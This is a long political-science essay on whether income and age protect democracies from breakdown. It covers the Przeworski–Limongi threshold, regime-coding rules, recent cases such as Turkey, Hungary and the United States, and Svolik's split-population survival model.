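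When Boix and Stokes turned the 1997 account into a formal model, they also found that the incentives that lead politicians in a rich democracy to keep holding elections would lead the rulers of a rich dictatorship to start holding them. The account therefore could not explain why wealth would preserve democracy without helping to create it. The 2000 book omits this account.

In Przeworski's later model, from *Democracy as an equilibrium* (2005), parties propose how much income to redistribute, and after the election they decide whether to accept the result or fight for dictatorship. A rich country can redistribute more than a poor one before the losers would rather fight, because losers in a rich country have more to lose by fighting.

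*Capitalism, Development, and Democracy* (Przeworski 2004) had outlined a simpler model in which the rich decide whether to back a military coup. The country's average income is *y*, scaled so that its lowest possible value is 1. Under democracy, a rich person has *D* times the average after taxes. Under a friendly dictatorship, that person would have a larger multiple, *A*, after paying off the army. The army supports the coup with probability *q*. If it refuses, the coup fails and the rich are reduced to the average income. They also enjoy that income less because they have to work for it. The number *μ*, which is below 1, represents this loss.

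With logarithmic utility, the condition for backing a coup can be written as

*q* ln(*Ay*) + (1 − *q*) *μ* ln(*y*) > ln(*Dy*)

which rearranges to

*q* ln(*A*) − ln(*D*) > (1 − *q*)(1 − *μ*) ln(*y*).

Average income now appears only on the right-hand side, which grows as the country becomes richer. As long as a coup might fail, the rich prefer not to attempt one once average income is high enough. Przeworski warned that the assumption about lost enjoyment is crucial. If *μ* were 1, the right-hand side would be zero at every income, and wealth would not protect democracy.

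The protection that income gives democracy also depends heavily on a coup's chance of success. Suppose that a rich person would have three times the average income under the dictatorship and twice the average under democracy, and that *μ* is 0.5. If the coup has a 70 percent chance of success, the rich stop backing it once the country's income exceeds 1.7 times the minimum. With an 80 percent chance, the threshold is 6.4 times the minimum. With a 90 percent chance it is about 370 times, while the highest income in the 1997 sample was 80 times the lowest. If success is certain, no income is high enough to deter them. Wealth deters the rich in this model only because the coup might fail, so anything that made success more likely would weaken its effect.

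In a dictatorship, the rich compare the share of their income that the army takes with the share that voters would take. Average income cancels out of that comparison, so growth does not make them more favorable to democracy. Przeworski gets this result, which the 1997 explanation lacked, by including the risk of losing a fight only when the country is a democracy. Boix and Stokes allowed for fights under both regimes and found that wealth favored democracy in both.

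Income may also protect democracy for reasons unrelated to the stakes of a coup. For example, richer countries have more educated people, who may be more committed to democracy. Przeworski and Limongi found that education improved a democracy's chances of survival, but that income still had a much stronger effect after they accounted for education. *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, calls the income finding robust but the explanations for it "mainly speculative". This is fair, because the models show only that wealth could protect democracy under certain assumptions, and the breakdown table does not test those assumptions.

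### The Argentine line

None of these explanations predicts a threshold at $6,055. That was Argentina's income in 1975, the year before its army overthrew the elected government.

The line's position depends on one country, Argentina. Nine democracies fell at incomes above $3,000, and four of them were Argentine. The other five were Uruguay in 1973 at $4,034, Chile in 1973 at $3,957, Suriname in 1980 at $3,923, Fiji in 1987 at $3,398 and Greece in 1967 at $3,176. Without Argentina in the sample, Uruguay would be the richest democracy to have fallen, and the line would be a third lower.

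Przeworski and Limongi treated breakdown at middle incomes as a peculiarity of the Southern Cone (Argentina and its neighbors). They were answering O'Donnell, who argued in the 1970s that South American democracies tended to fall at an intermediate stage of industrialization, once local producers had replaced the imports that were easiest to replace. They thought his theory drew on an extreme outlier. Their data support them insofar as the risk of breakdown does not rise at middle incomes anywhere in the table.

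Setting Argentina aside because it fell at a high income would be another choice made after seeing the outcome. A forecaster who wants to exclude it needs a reason to think the country being forecast is unlike Argentina, and the reason must be something an observer could have noticed before 1976.

Argentina also looks less unusual when compared with its own region. In *Level of Development and Democracy*, Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán (2002) studied 19 Latin American countries from 1945 to 1996. Countries with incomes between $1,200 and $1,799 in 1980 dollars were democracies in 59 percent of country-years. The share fell to 38 percent in the next income band and 23 percent in the one after that, then rose to 74 percent at the highest incomes. Countries outside Latin America in the same income range showed no such dip, and none of the existing theories that Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán tested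 could explain it.

Their result is not direct evidence that democracies in the middle bands were more likely to fall, because the share of years spent under democracy also depends on how long dictatorships last. In the 1997 data, a similar dip between $3,001 and $4,000 came from unusually durable dictatorships. By Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán's stricter test, only five full democracies had fallen, which was too few for them to study breakdowns separately. Still, their study is a reason to doubt that the worldwide relationship between income and democracy holds equally well in every region.

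A threshold chosen after the fact can be tested on later data. In a 2004 article, Przeworski extended the record to 1999 and found that 35 democracies had spent a total of about 1,000 years above $6,055 without a fall. The extension added roughly 260 country-years. This is better evidence than the original record, but only three of the 35 democracies were new. The rest had already survived above the threshold, so the extension mainly tested whether the same countries would last another nine years.

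### What remains without the line

Most of the evidence for an effect of income comes from well below the line. Of the 39 breakdowns, 35 happened at incomes of $4,000 or less, and only one of those was in Argentina. Within that range, the risk of breakdown fell from 12.5 percent to 3.3 percent as income rose.

The evidence is much thinner from $4,001 to $7,000, where four democracies fell in 341 country-years, three of them in Argentina. The risk seems to decline gradually if Argentina is included, but breakdowns almost stop at about $4,000 if it is excluded. The data cannot show which pattern is typical.

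Przeworski and Limongi also fitted a smooth curve to the whole sample. It gives an annual risk of breakdown of 9.8 percent below $1,000, 1.5 percent between $4,001 and $5,000, and 0.06 percent above $7,000. At that last rate, the 619 country-years above $7,000 would produce about 0.4 breakdowns on average, so it is not surprising that there were none. A risk that keeps falling as income rises but never reaches zero fits the record about as well as a threshold above which democracies are completely safe.

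The risk at a given income can also change over time. Democracies below $1,000 fell at a rate of 12.5 percent a year in the figures to 1990, but 8.9 percent in the figures to 1999. Between $1,001 and $3,000, the rate dropped from 4.9 to 3.7 percent. Richer democracies were still safer than poorer ones. Unless revisions to the data explain the lower rates within the same income bands, something other than income made democracies safer in the 1990s, and a forecaster cannot assume that it will last.

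## What counts as a fall, and the cases since 1990

Przeworski and Limongi had to define a breakdown before they could count 39 of them. They needed a rule for presidents who win a fair election and later close congress, and another for countries where one party has won every election since independence. Other researchers have used different rules, which can add falls to the record, remove them or change their dates. Since 1990 the choice of rule has mattered most for Turkey, Hungary and the United States, which are all near or above the income at which Argentina's democracy fell.

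### How a coding rule moves or removes a fall

The 1997 data come from a larger classification of 141 countries. Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues (1996) explain its rules in full in *Classifying Political Regimes*. Besides requiring contested elections, they use two rules that classify earlier years based on later events.

Alvarez and colleagues backdate a dictatorship if an elected government later bans its rivals, or unconstitutionally closes the legislature and rewrites the rules in its own favor. They treat the country as a dictatorship from the time that government took office. They infer that rulers who would not risk defeat later would not have accepted it earlier, and they admit that this is a leap. Failed attempts do not count: "if they tried and failed, the regime is democratic."

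The other is the rule against parties that have won more than two terms and never lost, which applies until the party loses an election and steps down. Together, the two rules had these effects:

| Country | Event | Entry in the data | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | President Marcos takes dictatorial powers in 1972 | Dictatorship from 1965 | Fall moves back seven years |
| Peru | President Fujimori closes congress in 1992 | Dictatorship from 1990 | Fall moves back two years |
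| Malaysia | Government closes parliament in 1969 | Dictatorship from independence in 1957 | Fall disappears |
| South Korea | President Park closes the legislature in 1972 | Dictatorship from 1961 | Fall disappears |
| Turkey | Army overthrows an elected government in 1960 | Dictatorship from 1950 | Fall disappears |

In the Philippines and Peru, a democratic government had come before the one that ended democracy, so backdating keeps the fall but shortens the democracy. Suppose a country has been democratic for ten years when it elects a leader who closes the legislature four years later. The country contributes one fall in 14 country-years if researchers date the fall to the closure, but one in ten if they backdate it to the election, which raises the measured risk. Backdating also matches the fall with an earlier year's income, which will be lower if the country has been growing. In Peru,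 it brought a fall into a dataset that ends two years before Fujimori closed congress.

Malaysia held three elections between 1957 and 1969, and its rulers closed parliament after losing their majority of the vote in the third. Because the same coalition had governed since independence, the data never list Malaysia as a democracy and therefore contain no breakdown there.

Only 76 of the 4,730 country-years in the classification are coded as dictatorships because of a later closure of the legislature, so this rule hardly changes the totals, but it has a larger effect on forecasting. In 1970, Marcos had won two clean elections and the legislature was still open, so an observer in Manila would have called the Philippines a democracy. The Philippines is coded as a dictatorship that year because Marcos closed the legislature in 1972. Years under elected leaders who went on to end democracy are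 therefore missing from the democratic years, while years under leaders who tried and failed are still included. A forecaster who wants to know how often democracies fall once an elected leader starts to threaten them can't get the answer from these codes.

The rule about parties that never lose affects 389 country-years, or 8 percent of the total. Alvarez and colleagues adopted it because of countries like Botswana, which held regular elections with little repression and no unusual allegations of fraud, but where the ruling party always won. They could not tell whether that party would give up power if it lost, as Japan's did in 1993, or suspend the constitution, as Malaysia's had. They preferred leaving out some real democracies to including some disguised dictatorships. In *Democracy and dictatorship revisited* (2010), Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland applied the same rules to 199 countries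 through 2008. By then the share of country-years that depended on this rule alone had risen to 11.9 percent, mostly because several former Soviet states held elections that their rulers always won.

This rule excludes cases of survival as well as falls. Turkey's Democratic Party won the elections of 1950, 1954 and 1957 and grew more repressive before the army overthrew it in 1960. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that most scholars consider the period democratic, but they code the coup as one dictatorship replacing another. The rule also excludes 25 years up to 1990 in which Botswana's elected government did not fall. Without a recount, we can't say whether the rule makes democracies look safer or more fragile overall.

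Later elections can also change how a country's earlier years are classified. Botswana's ruling party finally lost in 2024 and handed over power. If the electoral rules had stayed the same, a researcher applying the 1996 method today would have to reclassify nearly six decades of the country's history from dictatorship to democracy.

Svolik makes a different kind of exception in his data, treating a democracy as unbroken if it loses its sovereignty in a war for no more than five years. Under this rule, the German occupation of the Netherlands from May 1940 to May 1945 would not interrupt Dutch democracy. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that asks experts to score countries on hundreds of indicators, shows the Dutch score falling by 0.49 in 1940 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is the largest one-year drop for any country since 1789.

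Svolik's choice makes sense for a study of how democracies collapse from within, since we learn little about that from conquest. But it removes failures from western Europe, where many of the oldest and richest democracies are, and counts those democracies as older than if their age were measured from 1945. Their long unbroken records are therefore evidence only about domestic threats.

### Thailand and Turkey

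To compare recent cases with the 1997 threshold, we need their incomes in 1985 dollars. *Why Turkey’s authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (Jason Brownlee, Good Authority, 2016) puts Argentina's 1975 income at $8,043 in 2005 prices. The same income is $6,055 in the original finding, in 1985 dollars, so the simplest conversion is to reduce Brownlee's figures by about a quarter.

Thailand is the clearest case of breakdown, because its army removed elected governments in 2006 and 2014. Both coups are falls under the 1997 rules, and *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, an article that calls earlier claims of a global democratic recession overstated, also lists Thailand as a collapse. It is less clear whether Thailand's income was above the line. In *Professor Przeworski*, a 2026 interview, Przeworski told Gultasli that Thailand was the only democracy since his 1997 article to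 have fallen at a "slightly higher" income than Argentina's, but he did not say which coup he meant. Two years after the 2014 coup, Brownlee thought that no democracy had yet fallen above the line and that Turkey might become the first, so he must have placed Thailand below it.

International income comparisons are too rough for small differences to mean much. Argentina had already shown that a democracy can fall at about its level of income. Thailand is another example, but it provides little evidence about countries three times as rich.

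Turkey looks like a clearer exception. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party has governed since 2002. It lost its parliamentary majority in June 2015, but no party formed a government. It won a new election that November, after months of fighting between the state and Kurdish militants and pressure on a rival party. The political scientist Larry Diamond had already dated the breakdown of Turkish democracy to 2014, but Freedom House still considered Turkey an electoral democracy in 2015.

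According to Brownlee, Turkey's income in 2010 was more than a quarter above Argentina's in 1975, or at least $7,500 in 1985 dollars. Turkey was even richer by 2014. If Diamond's date and Brownlee's figures are both right, Turkey's democracy fell at an income well above the line.

The 1997 rules would instead date Turkey's dictatorship from November 2002, when Erdoğan's party took office, because the party has held office for more than two terms without losing it in an election. Przeworski and Limongi matched each breakdown with the previous year's income, which here means income in 2001. Brownlee puts Turkey's income in 2003 at $8,300 in 2005 prices, only 3 percent above the threshold, and the economy had grown by much more than 3 percent since the recession of 2001. Turkey's income in 2001 was therefore below the threshold, so under these rules the breakdown is not a counterexample.

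The conversion also has a problem. Turkey's 1980 coup is a breakdown in the original data, and Brownlee gives Turkey's income at the time as about $5,300, or $4,000 in 1985 dollars. But Przeworski and Limongi did not include Turkey in their list of democracies that had fallen above $3,000, so its income in their data must have been lower. Revisions to the international price data seem to have raised Turkey's income relative to Argentina's by about a third or more.

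If we start from the original data and add the growth implied by Brownlee's figures, Turkey's income in 2010 is less than about $6,000, just under the threshold. Growth could have taken it past the threshold by 2014, but not by much. Turkey clearly exceeds the threshold only if we use both the later date and the later price data.

### Hungary and two smaller disputes

Hungary's income had reached $5,650 in 1985 dollars by 1987, under communist rule, and needed to grow by only another 7 percent to pass the Argentine line. It was well past the line when Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, so the dispute is about whether Hungary's democracy fell, not about its income.

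V-Dem's annual reports stopped counting Hungary as a democracy in 2020 and called it an electoral autocracy, a regime that holds multiparty elections but falls short of democratic standards. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* classifies Hungary as a case of backsliding, and Thailand and Venezuela as collapses.

Hungary would have been hard to classify under the 1997 rules before 2026. Orbán rewrote the electoral law, but he had the parliamentary majority needed to do so and never closed parliament. By 2018 his party, Fidesz, had begun a third consecutive term, which would normally make the country a dictatorship under those rules. But Fidesz had also governed from 1998 to 2002 and left office after losing an election. Alvarez and colleagues classify Britain as a democracy during long periods of Conservative rule partly because the Conservatives had accepted defeat before.

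They also had a statistical reason to be suspicious of governments like Orbán's. They calculated that a country where one party holds more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature has only about a 12 percent chance of being a democracy. Fidesz won more than two-thirds of the seats four times in a row. The 12 percent figure is partly circular, since it depends on their own classification of democracies.

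Hungarian voters removed Orbán's government from office in 2026. Cheibub and colleagues treat a government as democratic if it loses under the same electoral rules that brought it to power, and they apply that judgment back to the last change in those rules. A researcher who in 2025 had dated a Hungarian breakdown to 2010 would now have to reclassify most or all of the years since then as democratic.

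Two other countries may have fallen above the line. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* lists Venezuela as a collapse. Its income was $6,939 in 1957, under an earlier dictatorship, but its economy later declined for a long time. Brownlee leaves oil out of his income comparison, which places Venezuela below the line. The 1997 article excluded only countries that earned at least half of their income from oil, and Venezuela was not one of them. Brownlee and Miao named the Maldives as an exception, along with Turkey. The Maldives resembles Hungary in that its president, Abdulla Yameen, lost an election in 2018 and left office.

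| Case | Income in 1985 dollars | Verdicts | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, 2006 and 2014 | Close to $6,055 | Two falls under the 1997 rules; a collapse in *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* | Slightly, according to Przeworski |
| Turkey, dated to 2014 | From about $6,000 to more than $7,500 | A fall according to Diamond; still an electoral democracy in 2015 according to Freedom House | Depends on the price data |
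| Turkey, dated to 2002 | Below $6,055 | A fall under the 1997 rules | No |
| Hungary | Well above $6,055 | A fall according to V-Dem; no lasting fall under the 1997 rules | Yes, if it fell |
| Venezuela | Uncertain | A collapse in *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* | Uncertain, even with oil included |

A researcher could therefore report anywhere from no falls above the Argentine line since 1990 to about half a dozen, but has to apply the same rules to the whole record. Someone who counts Hungary as a fall by V-Dem's standard can't simply add it to the clean record from 1950 to 1990, because that standard might add or remove falls in those decades and would also change the number of democratic years. The rules behind the clean record would have missed some elected governments that tilted elections heavily but eventually lost one.

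### The United States in 2025 and 2026

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index combines the quality of elections with the strength of checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, by far the largest one-year drop in the country's history. It was about three times as large as the next-largest drop anywhere that year. Only 36 of the 25,464 country-years with data since 1789 show a larger drop.

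V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues) says that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than fifty years. It found the greatest damage in the legislature's ability to restrain the president, where the score fell by a third to its lowest point in over a century. V-Dem still classes the country as an electoral democracy (Verfassungsblog, *Losing Liberal Democracy*, 2026). An electoral democracy has free and fair elections and the freedoms needed to contest them, but may lack the checks that would make it a liberal one. By V-Dem's classification, democracy in the United States has backslid severely but has not broken down.

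V-Dem also has an Electoral Democracy Index, on which the American score fell from 0.84 to 0.74. This index could not have fallen much further in one year, because the experts score the conduct of elections only when an election takes place, so the 2025 ratings still describe the 2024 election. Indicators of suffrage and freedom of association changed little or not at all.

The evidence is stronger for a decline in checks and liberties than in electoral democracy. V-Dem reports each estimate with a range that has a 68 percent chance of containing the true score. For 2025 the range is 0.51 to 0.62 on the liberal index and 0.69 to 0.79 on the electoral one. Doubling the width gives roughly the 95 percent range that researchers more often use. The top of the liberal range is then about 0.67, still well below the 2024 estimate, while the top of the electoral range is about 0.84, the same as the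 2024 estimate.

Levitsky and Way (2026), in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*, go further than V-Dem and argue that the United States became a competitive authoritarian regime during Donald Trump's second presidency. *Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way 2010) defines this as a civilian regime in which elections are the main way to gain power but incumbents abuse the state to give themselves a significant advantage. In the 2026 article, they say that the administration used federal law enforcement and other agencies against its critics and against universities, law firms and news organizations, and that gerrymandering and money extracted from companies under pressure made elections less fair. They scored the country on eleven criteria from their earlier study of 35 regimes and found it comparable to Hungary under Orbán.

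Because they used criteria they had devised for other countries, it is harder to argue that they changed the criteria to fit Trump. They still had to judge how serious each abuse was, and others could judge differently. They also think the new regime is unlikely to last, because the United States' wealth, private sector and civil society give the opposition a good chance of winning power in an election.

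That prediction makes their category overlap with the usual definition of democracy. If voters can remove the government and probably will, the country still fills its offices through contested elections that incumbents can lose. Levitsky and Way would answer that opposition parties sometimes win unfair elections, and that a system in which the government uses the police and prosecutors against its rivals is not democratic merely because the rivals have a chance. The disagreement is partly about what "democracy" means and partly about how much abuse there can be in an election before the opposition no longer has a real chance.

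The rules of the 1997 article do not measure that kind of abuse. Alvarez and colleagues considered using reports of electoral fraud and concluded that they had no standard way to check them, since losing parties often allege fraud whether or not it happened. Under their rules, the United States at the end of 2025 was a democracy:

- Voters elected the president and Congress.
- More than one party competed.
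- The government had not closed Congress.
- The president's party had been in office for less than one term and had left the presidency after losing the election of 2020.

Trump's attempt to stay in office after that election does not change the classification, because it failed. In February 2025 Przeworski reached the same conclusion using his own definition. He said that Trump had won a fair election and that nothing he had done so far disqualified the country as a democracy, though many of his measures broke the law. By 2026 Przeworski was more worried, and in Gultasli's interview he said that there was no worldwide crisis of democracy but that American democracy was "truly in danger". He called this danger largely exceptional among rich countries with long democratic traditions.

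The midterm elections of November 2026 could not by themselves settle the question under the 1997 rules. Cheibub and colleagues count a change of power only when an election replaces the chief executive, and a midterm leaves the president in place whichever party gains seats. The midterms matter for a different requirement, that the winners of an election take office. They also give V-Dem's experts a national election under the second Trump administration to score, so the next release should be much better evidence about American elections than the 2025 scores.

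### Expert judgment and its critics

Some political scientists doubt that expert scores reliably measure backsliding. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Anne Meng and Andrew Little, who had all but ruled out major backsliding in the United States in 2020, examined worldwide indicators that require little judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They considered that experts might have become harsher, perhaps because news about backsliding had made them more pessimistic. They also considered that leaders might have turned to subtler methods that simple indicators do not detect.

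V-Dem guards against individual bias mainly by having several experts, usually five or more, rate each indicator independently. This works well when one expert has an unusual opinion, but less well when all of them follow the same news and share the same alarm.

The two sides disagree less about the global trend than headlines suggest. The steering committee of V-Dem says that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Nord and colleagues emphasize that democracy is back to its 1978 level for the average person in the world, a measure that gives populous countries such as India far more weight than small ones. When they count every country equally, they find that democracy is back to its 1995 level. In the interview, Przeworski questioned what it means to say that most of the world's population lives under authoritarian governments. That question does not affect estimates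 of annual risk, because they count a year of democracy in Iceland as much as a year in the United States.

The critics' argument is weaker when applied to the American drop. If experts everywhere had become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen in many countries at once, but V-Dem found little change in the vast majority of them between 2024 and 2025. Experts on the United States may still have overreacted to a president whom many academics strongly oppose. They could have exaggerated the importance of events, but some of the events behind the scores are matters of record. For example, Przeworski noted within weeks of the inauguration that the administration was pursuing policies that courts had temporarily blocked.

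The weakness of simple indicators is that they respond slowly. The United States elects a president every four years, so a measure based on whether incumbents lose could not register a problem that began in 2025 until 2028 at the earliest. In Hungary, sixteen years passed before voters showed that they could remove Orbán. An indicator that is hard to dispute but changes only after the outcome is much more useful for writing history than for giving a warning.

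Staffan Lindberg, the founder of V-Dem, said in an interview quoted by Verfassungsblog that Trump had suppressed democratic institutions in one year as much as Orbán had in about four and Erdoğan in about ten. This comparison is only about speed. It does not show that the United States will end up where Turkey did, since even Orbán's government eventually lost an election.

### Whether a restored democracy ever fell

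Hungary's sixteen years under Orbán can be classified in two ways now that he has lost the 2026 election. Under the 1997 rules, Hungary remained a democracy, at least from 2014, when it held its first election under Orbán's new electoral law. Under V-Dem's classification, democracy broke down, and its recovery would count as a new transition. Levitsky and Way could agree with V-Dem about the breakdown even though Orbán lost, because they think a change of government does not prove that democracy survived intact.

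Orbán's defeat is strong evidence that an opposition could win in 2026, but weaker evidence about 2018 or 2022, when Fidesz won easily and did not have to decide whether to accept a loss. Alvarez and colleagues recognized that a party that gives up power today might have refused to do so ten years earlier. For this reason, Cheibub and colleagues date Mexican democracy only from 2000, when the party that had won every presidential election for seven decades handed over the presidency, because a 1996 agreement had taken control of the electoral authority away from that party. Hungary had no comparable reform before Orbán lost, so the case for counting his later terms as democratic is stronger than it was for Mexico's earlier governments.

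How to classify Hungary depends on what a forecaster wants to predict. It probably counts as a survivor if the question is whether a country will stop holding elections that the government can lose. But a forecaster estimating the chance that a leader will capture the courts, the media and much of the state for several years should count it as a failure, because leaving it out on the grounds that voters eventually regained control would be survivorship bias.

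The classification of the United States also depends on what happens next. If voters replace the president's party in 2028 under the present electoral rules, American democracy will count as unbroken under the 1997 method, while Levitsky and Way will count it as having lapsed and returned. If the government instead closes Congress unconstitutionally and rewrites the rules to stay in power, the fall will be dated to January 2025 under the 1997 method. The years 2025 and 2026, which now count as years of survival for the world's richest large democracy, would then be reclassified as years of dictatorship.

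## Why surviving democracies look safer with age

Once a researcher has set the rules for dating a fall, every democracy in the record has an age at which it fell or at which the data ended. Young democracies fall much more often than old ones. Sorting alone could produce this pattern, as in the invented example of 100 democracies, but that example assumed that half of them were fragile. In his 2008 article, Svolik estimated the sizes of the two groups from real data.

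### A model with two kinds of democracy

His data contain 193 spells of democracy, which are unbroken runs of democratic years in one country. By the end of the data, 74 spells (38 percent) had ended in dictatorship and 119 were still going. Many of the survivors were young, so the share that will eventually fall must be higher than 38 percent.

Most survival models assume that every subject eventually fails, but a split-population model allows for a group that never does. Medical statisticians use such models for diseases in which treatment cures some patients while others relapse, and nobody can tell at discharge who has been cured. In Svolik's version, consolidated democracies correspond to the cured patients. Transitional democracies face a risk of falling that changes with age, and each would eventually fall if it stayed transitional.

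Let *π* be the share of democracies that are immune from the start. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that a transitional democracy is still standing at age *t*, and *f*(*t*) the rate at which transitional democracies fall at exactly that age. Each spell then contributes one of two terms to the calculation:

- A democracy that fell at age *t* must have been transitional. The probability of seeing this is (1 − *π*) *f*(*t*).
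- A democracy still standing at age *t* is either immune or a transitional democracy that has not fallen yet. The probability of seeing this is *π* + (1 − *π*) *S*(*t*).

The likelihood is the product of these terms over all 193 spells, and the estimates are the values that maximize it. The second term covers both possibilities for a surviving country, so nobody has to label it as one type or the other.

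The researcher also has to choose a shape for *S*(*t*). The estimates here use the log-logistic curve, *S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*λt*)^*p*), which allows the annual risk to rise and then decline. Svolik estimated *π* at 0.42, the scale *λ* at 0.080 and the shape *p* at 1.72. With these values, half of the transitional democracies fall within twelve and a half years, and their annual risk peaks at 7 percent around the tenth year.

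The estimate of *π* depends mostly on old democracies. A transitional democracy has an 8 percent chance of reaching age 52. If all democracies were transitional, very few would grow old, so the model accounts for the many that did by placing them in the immune group. Survival to age five provides almost no evidence of immunity, since 83 percent of transitional democracies get that far. The evidence for an immune group therefore effectively comes from a good deal fewer than 193 spells.

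If 42 percent of the 193 democracies were immune, as estimated, about 112 were transitional. Only 74 had fallen, so about 38 of the 119 survivors were still at risk.

### What age reveals about a survivor

Bayes' rule turns these estimates into the probability that a particular survivor is consolidated. It divides the share of democracies that are immune by the share of all democracies, immune or not, that reach age *t*:

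*P*(consolidated, given survival to age *t*) = *π* / [*π* + (1 − *π*) *S*(*t*)]

At 20 years, *λt* is 1.6, and 1.6 raised to the power 1.72 is 2.24, so *S*(20), the share of transitional democracies that survive, is 1/3.24, or 0.31. Of every 100 democracies founded, 42 are consolidated and therefore immune, and about 18 of the 58 transitional ones survive. The probability that a surviving democracy is consolidated is then 42/60, or 70 percent. At 52 years, *S* is 0.079, fewer than five of the 58 transitional democracies remain, and the probability rises to 90 percent.

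The average annual risk at any age is the probability that a surviving democracy is transitional, multiplied by the risk that transitional democracies face at that age.

| Age in years | Probability of being consolidated | Annual risk if transitional | Average annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 55% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 70% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 80% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
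| 52 | 90% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 96% | 1.7% | 0.06% |

A 90 percent probability of being consolidated leaves an annual risk of about 0.3 percent, or 1 in 330. Over the following twenty years, this adds up to a 4 percent chance of breakdown, close to Brownlee and Miao's 3 percent for a democracy with an income of $20,000. All of these figures assume that the three estimates are exact, so they look more precise than they are.

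Average risk peaks in the seventh year and drops to about an eleventh of that level by age 52. Most of the decline comes from sorting, as the transitional share of surviving democracies shrinks from half at seven years to a tenth at 52. The rest comes from a drop in the transitional democracies' own risk, from 6.6 to 3.0 percent a year.

Even that smaller drop need not mean that any country became safer. If every transitional democracy becomes more vulnerable as it ages, but some are several times more fragile than others, the most fragile fall first, and the average risk of those remaining rises for a while and then declines. If the differences in fragility follow an exponential distribution, the result is exactly the log-logistic curve. The same three estimates therefore fit equally well whether democracies become safer with age or never do, and we cannot tell which is true from the ages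 at which democracies fell.

Svolik would accept much of this. He built the model because survival does not prove consolidation, and he found that models without an immune group greatly underestimate the risk of early falls and overestimate the risk of late ones. He still concluded that many existing democracies really are consolidated, and he estimates that about two in three of the survivors are. Anyone who cites survivorship bias to dismiss the record of old democracies has to explain why so many of them have survived.

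### Who is immune, and when the others fall

In the fuller version of the model, a country's traits can affect its chance of being immune, or the timing of its fall if it is not. Ordinary models combine these two effects. Svolik found that countries were more likely to be immune if they were richer at the transition to democracy or had no presidential executive, and that the kind of dictatorship that came before also mattered. None of these traits affected when a transitional democracy fell, but recessions did.

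On this account, a recession brings down only democracies that would have fallen eventually. Przeworski and Limongi's figures on economic crises fit this well, since poor democracies often fell in crisis years and rich ones hardly ever did. *What Makes Democracies Endure?*, a 1996 article based on the same 101 democracies as the 1997 one, also supports the result on presidents. It lists parliamentary institutions, affluence and growth among the few conditions that help a country to be democratic the following year. It does not list the age of the democracy. Presidential systems are concentrated in Latin America, however, so part of their poor record may be due to the region's armies rather than the office of president.

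The United States is an outlier in the model. It was poor by modern standards when it became a democracy, and it has a president. Both traits predict that a democracy will fall, yet the American one has lasted about two centuries. By Bayes' rule, if a country's traits gave it only a 5 percent chance of being immune, 200 years of survival would raise that to 86 percent, and a starting chance of 1 percent would rise to 55 percent. How likely a very old democracy with unfavorable origins is to be immune therefore depends on how unfavorable they were, which one country's history is not enough to determine.

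Przeworski (2021), in *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History*, used a country's current income and its past changes of government to estimate the probability of a constitutional breakdown in the United States in 2020 at around 1 in a billion. Leaving the United States out of the data did not change his results. His model disagrees with Svolik's because Svolik fixes a country's type at its transition, when the United States looked weak, while Przeworski uses its traits today, when it looks stronger than almost any other democracy.

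### Zero risk and very low risk

In the split-population model, a consolidated democracy has zero risk of falling in any year, which no finite record can establish. If 44 percent of democracies instead had a 0.1 percent risk of falling each year, and the other 56 percent followed the same curve as Svolik's transitional democracies, the share of all democracies still standing would differ from the share in his model by no more than about half a percentage point at any age up to 52. With 193 spells, chance alone moves that share by several points, so a difference this small would not be detectable.

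In the version where the sturdy group is immune, the average risk at age 100 is 0.06 percent a year, and almost all of it belongs to a few transitional democracies that have been lucky. If the sturdy group is not immune, the average risk at that age is 0.16 percent a year. Most of that risk is spread over the whole group, and the average will not fall below 0.1 percent however long the democracies survive.

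An analyst can use the model without believing in zero risk. "Immune" then means that the risk is too low to measure over the lifetimes in the data, and the table gives the probabilities of belonging to that low-risk group. But the analyst can't conclude from a 96 percent chance of being in the group that the total risk comes only from the other 4 percent, because the risk within the group may not be zero.

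### Age and income

Most of the oldest democracies are also rich, so age may appear protective only because it accompanies wealth. In their 2000 book, Przeworski and his co-authors found that new democracies were more likely to fail than established ones, but that the difference disappeared once they accounted for income.

*Democratic Transitions* (Epstein, Bates and colleagues, 2006) covers 169 countries from 1960 to 2000. It counts a country as a full democracy if it scores 8 or more in the Polity database, which rates regimes from −10 to +10. The risk of leaving full democracy rose for the first seven years and then declined. Svolik's estimates also imply a peak at about seven years, which makes the result more credible because the two studies define democracy differently. When Epstein and colleagues held income at its average, the risk instead rose for about twenty years and then levelled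 off.

Epstein and colleagues credited the decline in the raw figures to income growth, which could hide a risk that rises with age. They estimated that a doubling of income per person cut the risk of leaving full democracy by about 72 percent. At that rate, growth of 2 percent a year would halve a country's risk in twenty years, enough to offset a substantial increase with age.

Sorting by income also raises the average income of the surviving democracies, even if no country grows. Adjusting for income removes the effects of both growth and sorting, so the adjusted curve can't show how much each contributed.

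The curve also doesn't rule out a modest benefit from age, which could easily go undetected in the data behind it. Full democracies lost that status only 28 times in 1,524 country-years, and few of these changes can have come late in a democracy's life. In 12 of the 28 cases, the country became a partial democracy, with a score from 1 to 7, which many researchers would not count as a fall.

Epstein and colleagues also gave each country a hidden multiplier that raised or lowered its risk throughout, to allow for fragility their other variables missed. These multipliers were statistically significant for full democracies in every version of the model, including those that controlled for income, growth, trade and earlier setbacks. So countries with similar incomes still differ in fragility, and some sorting must take place on unmeasured traits.

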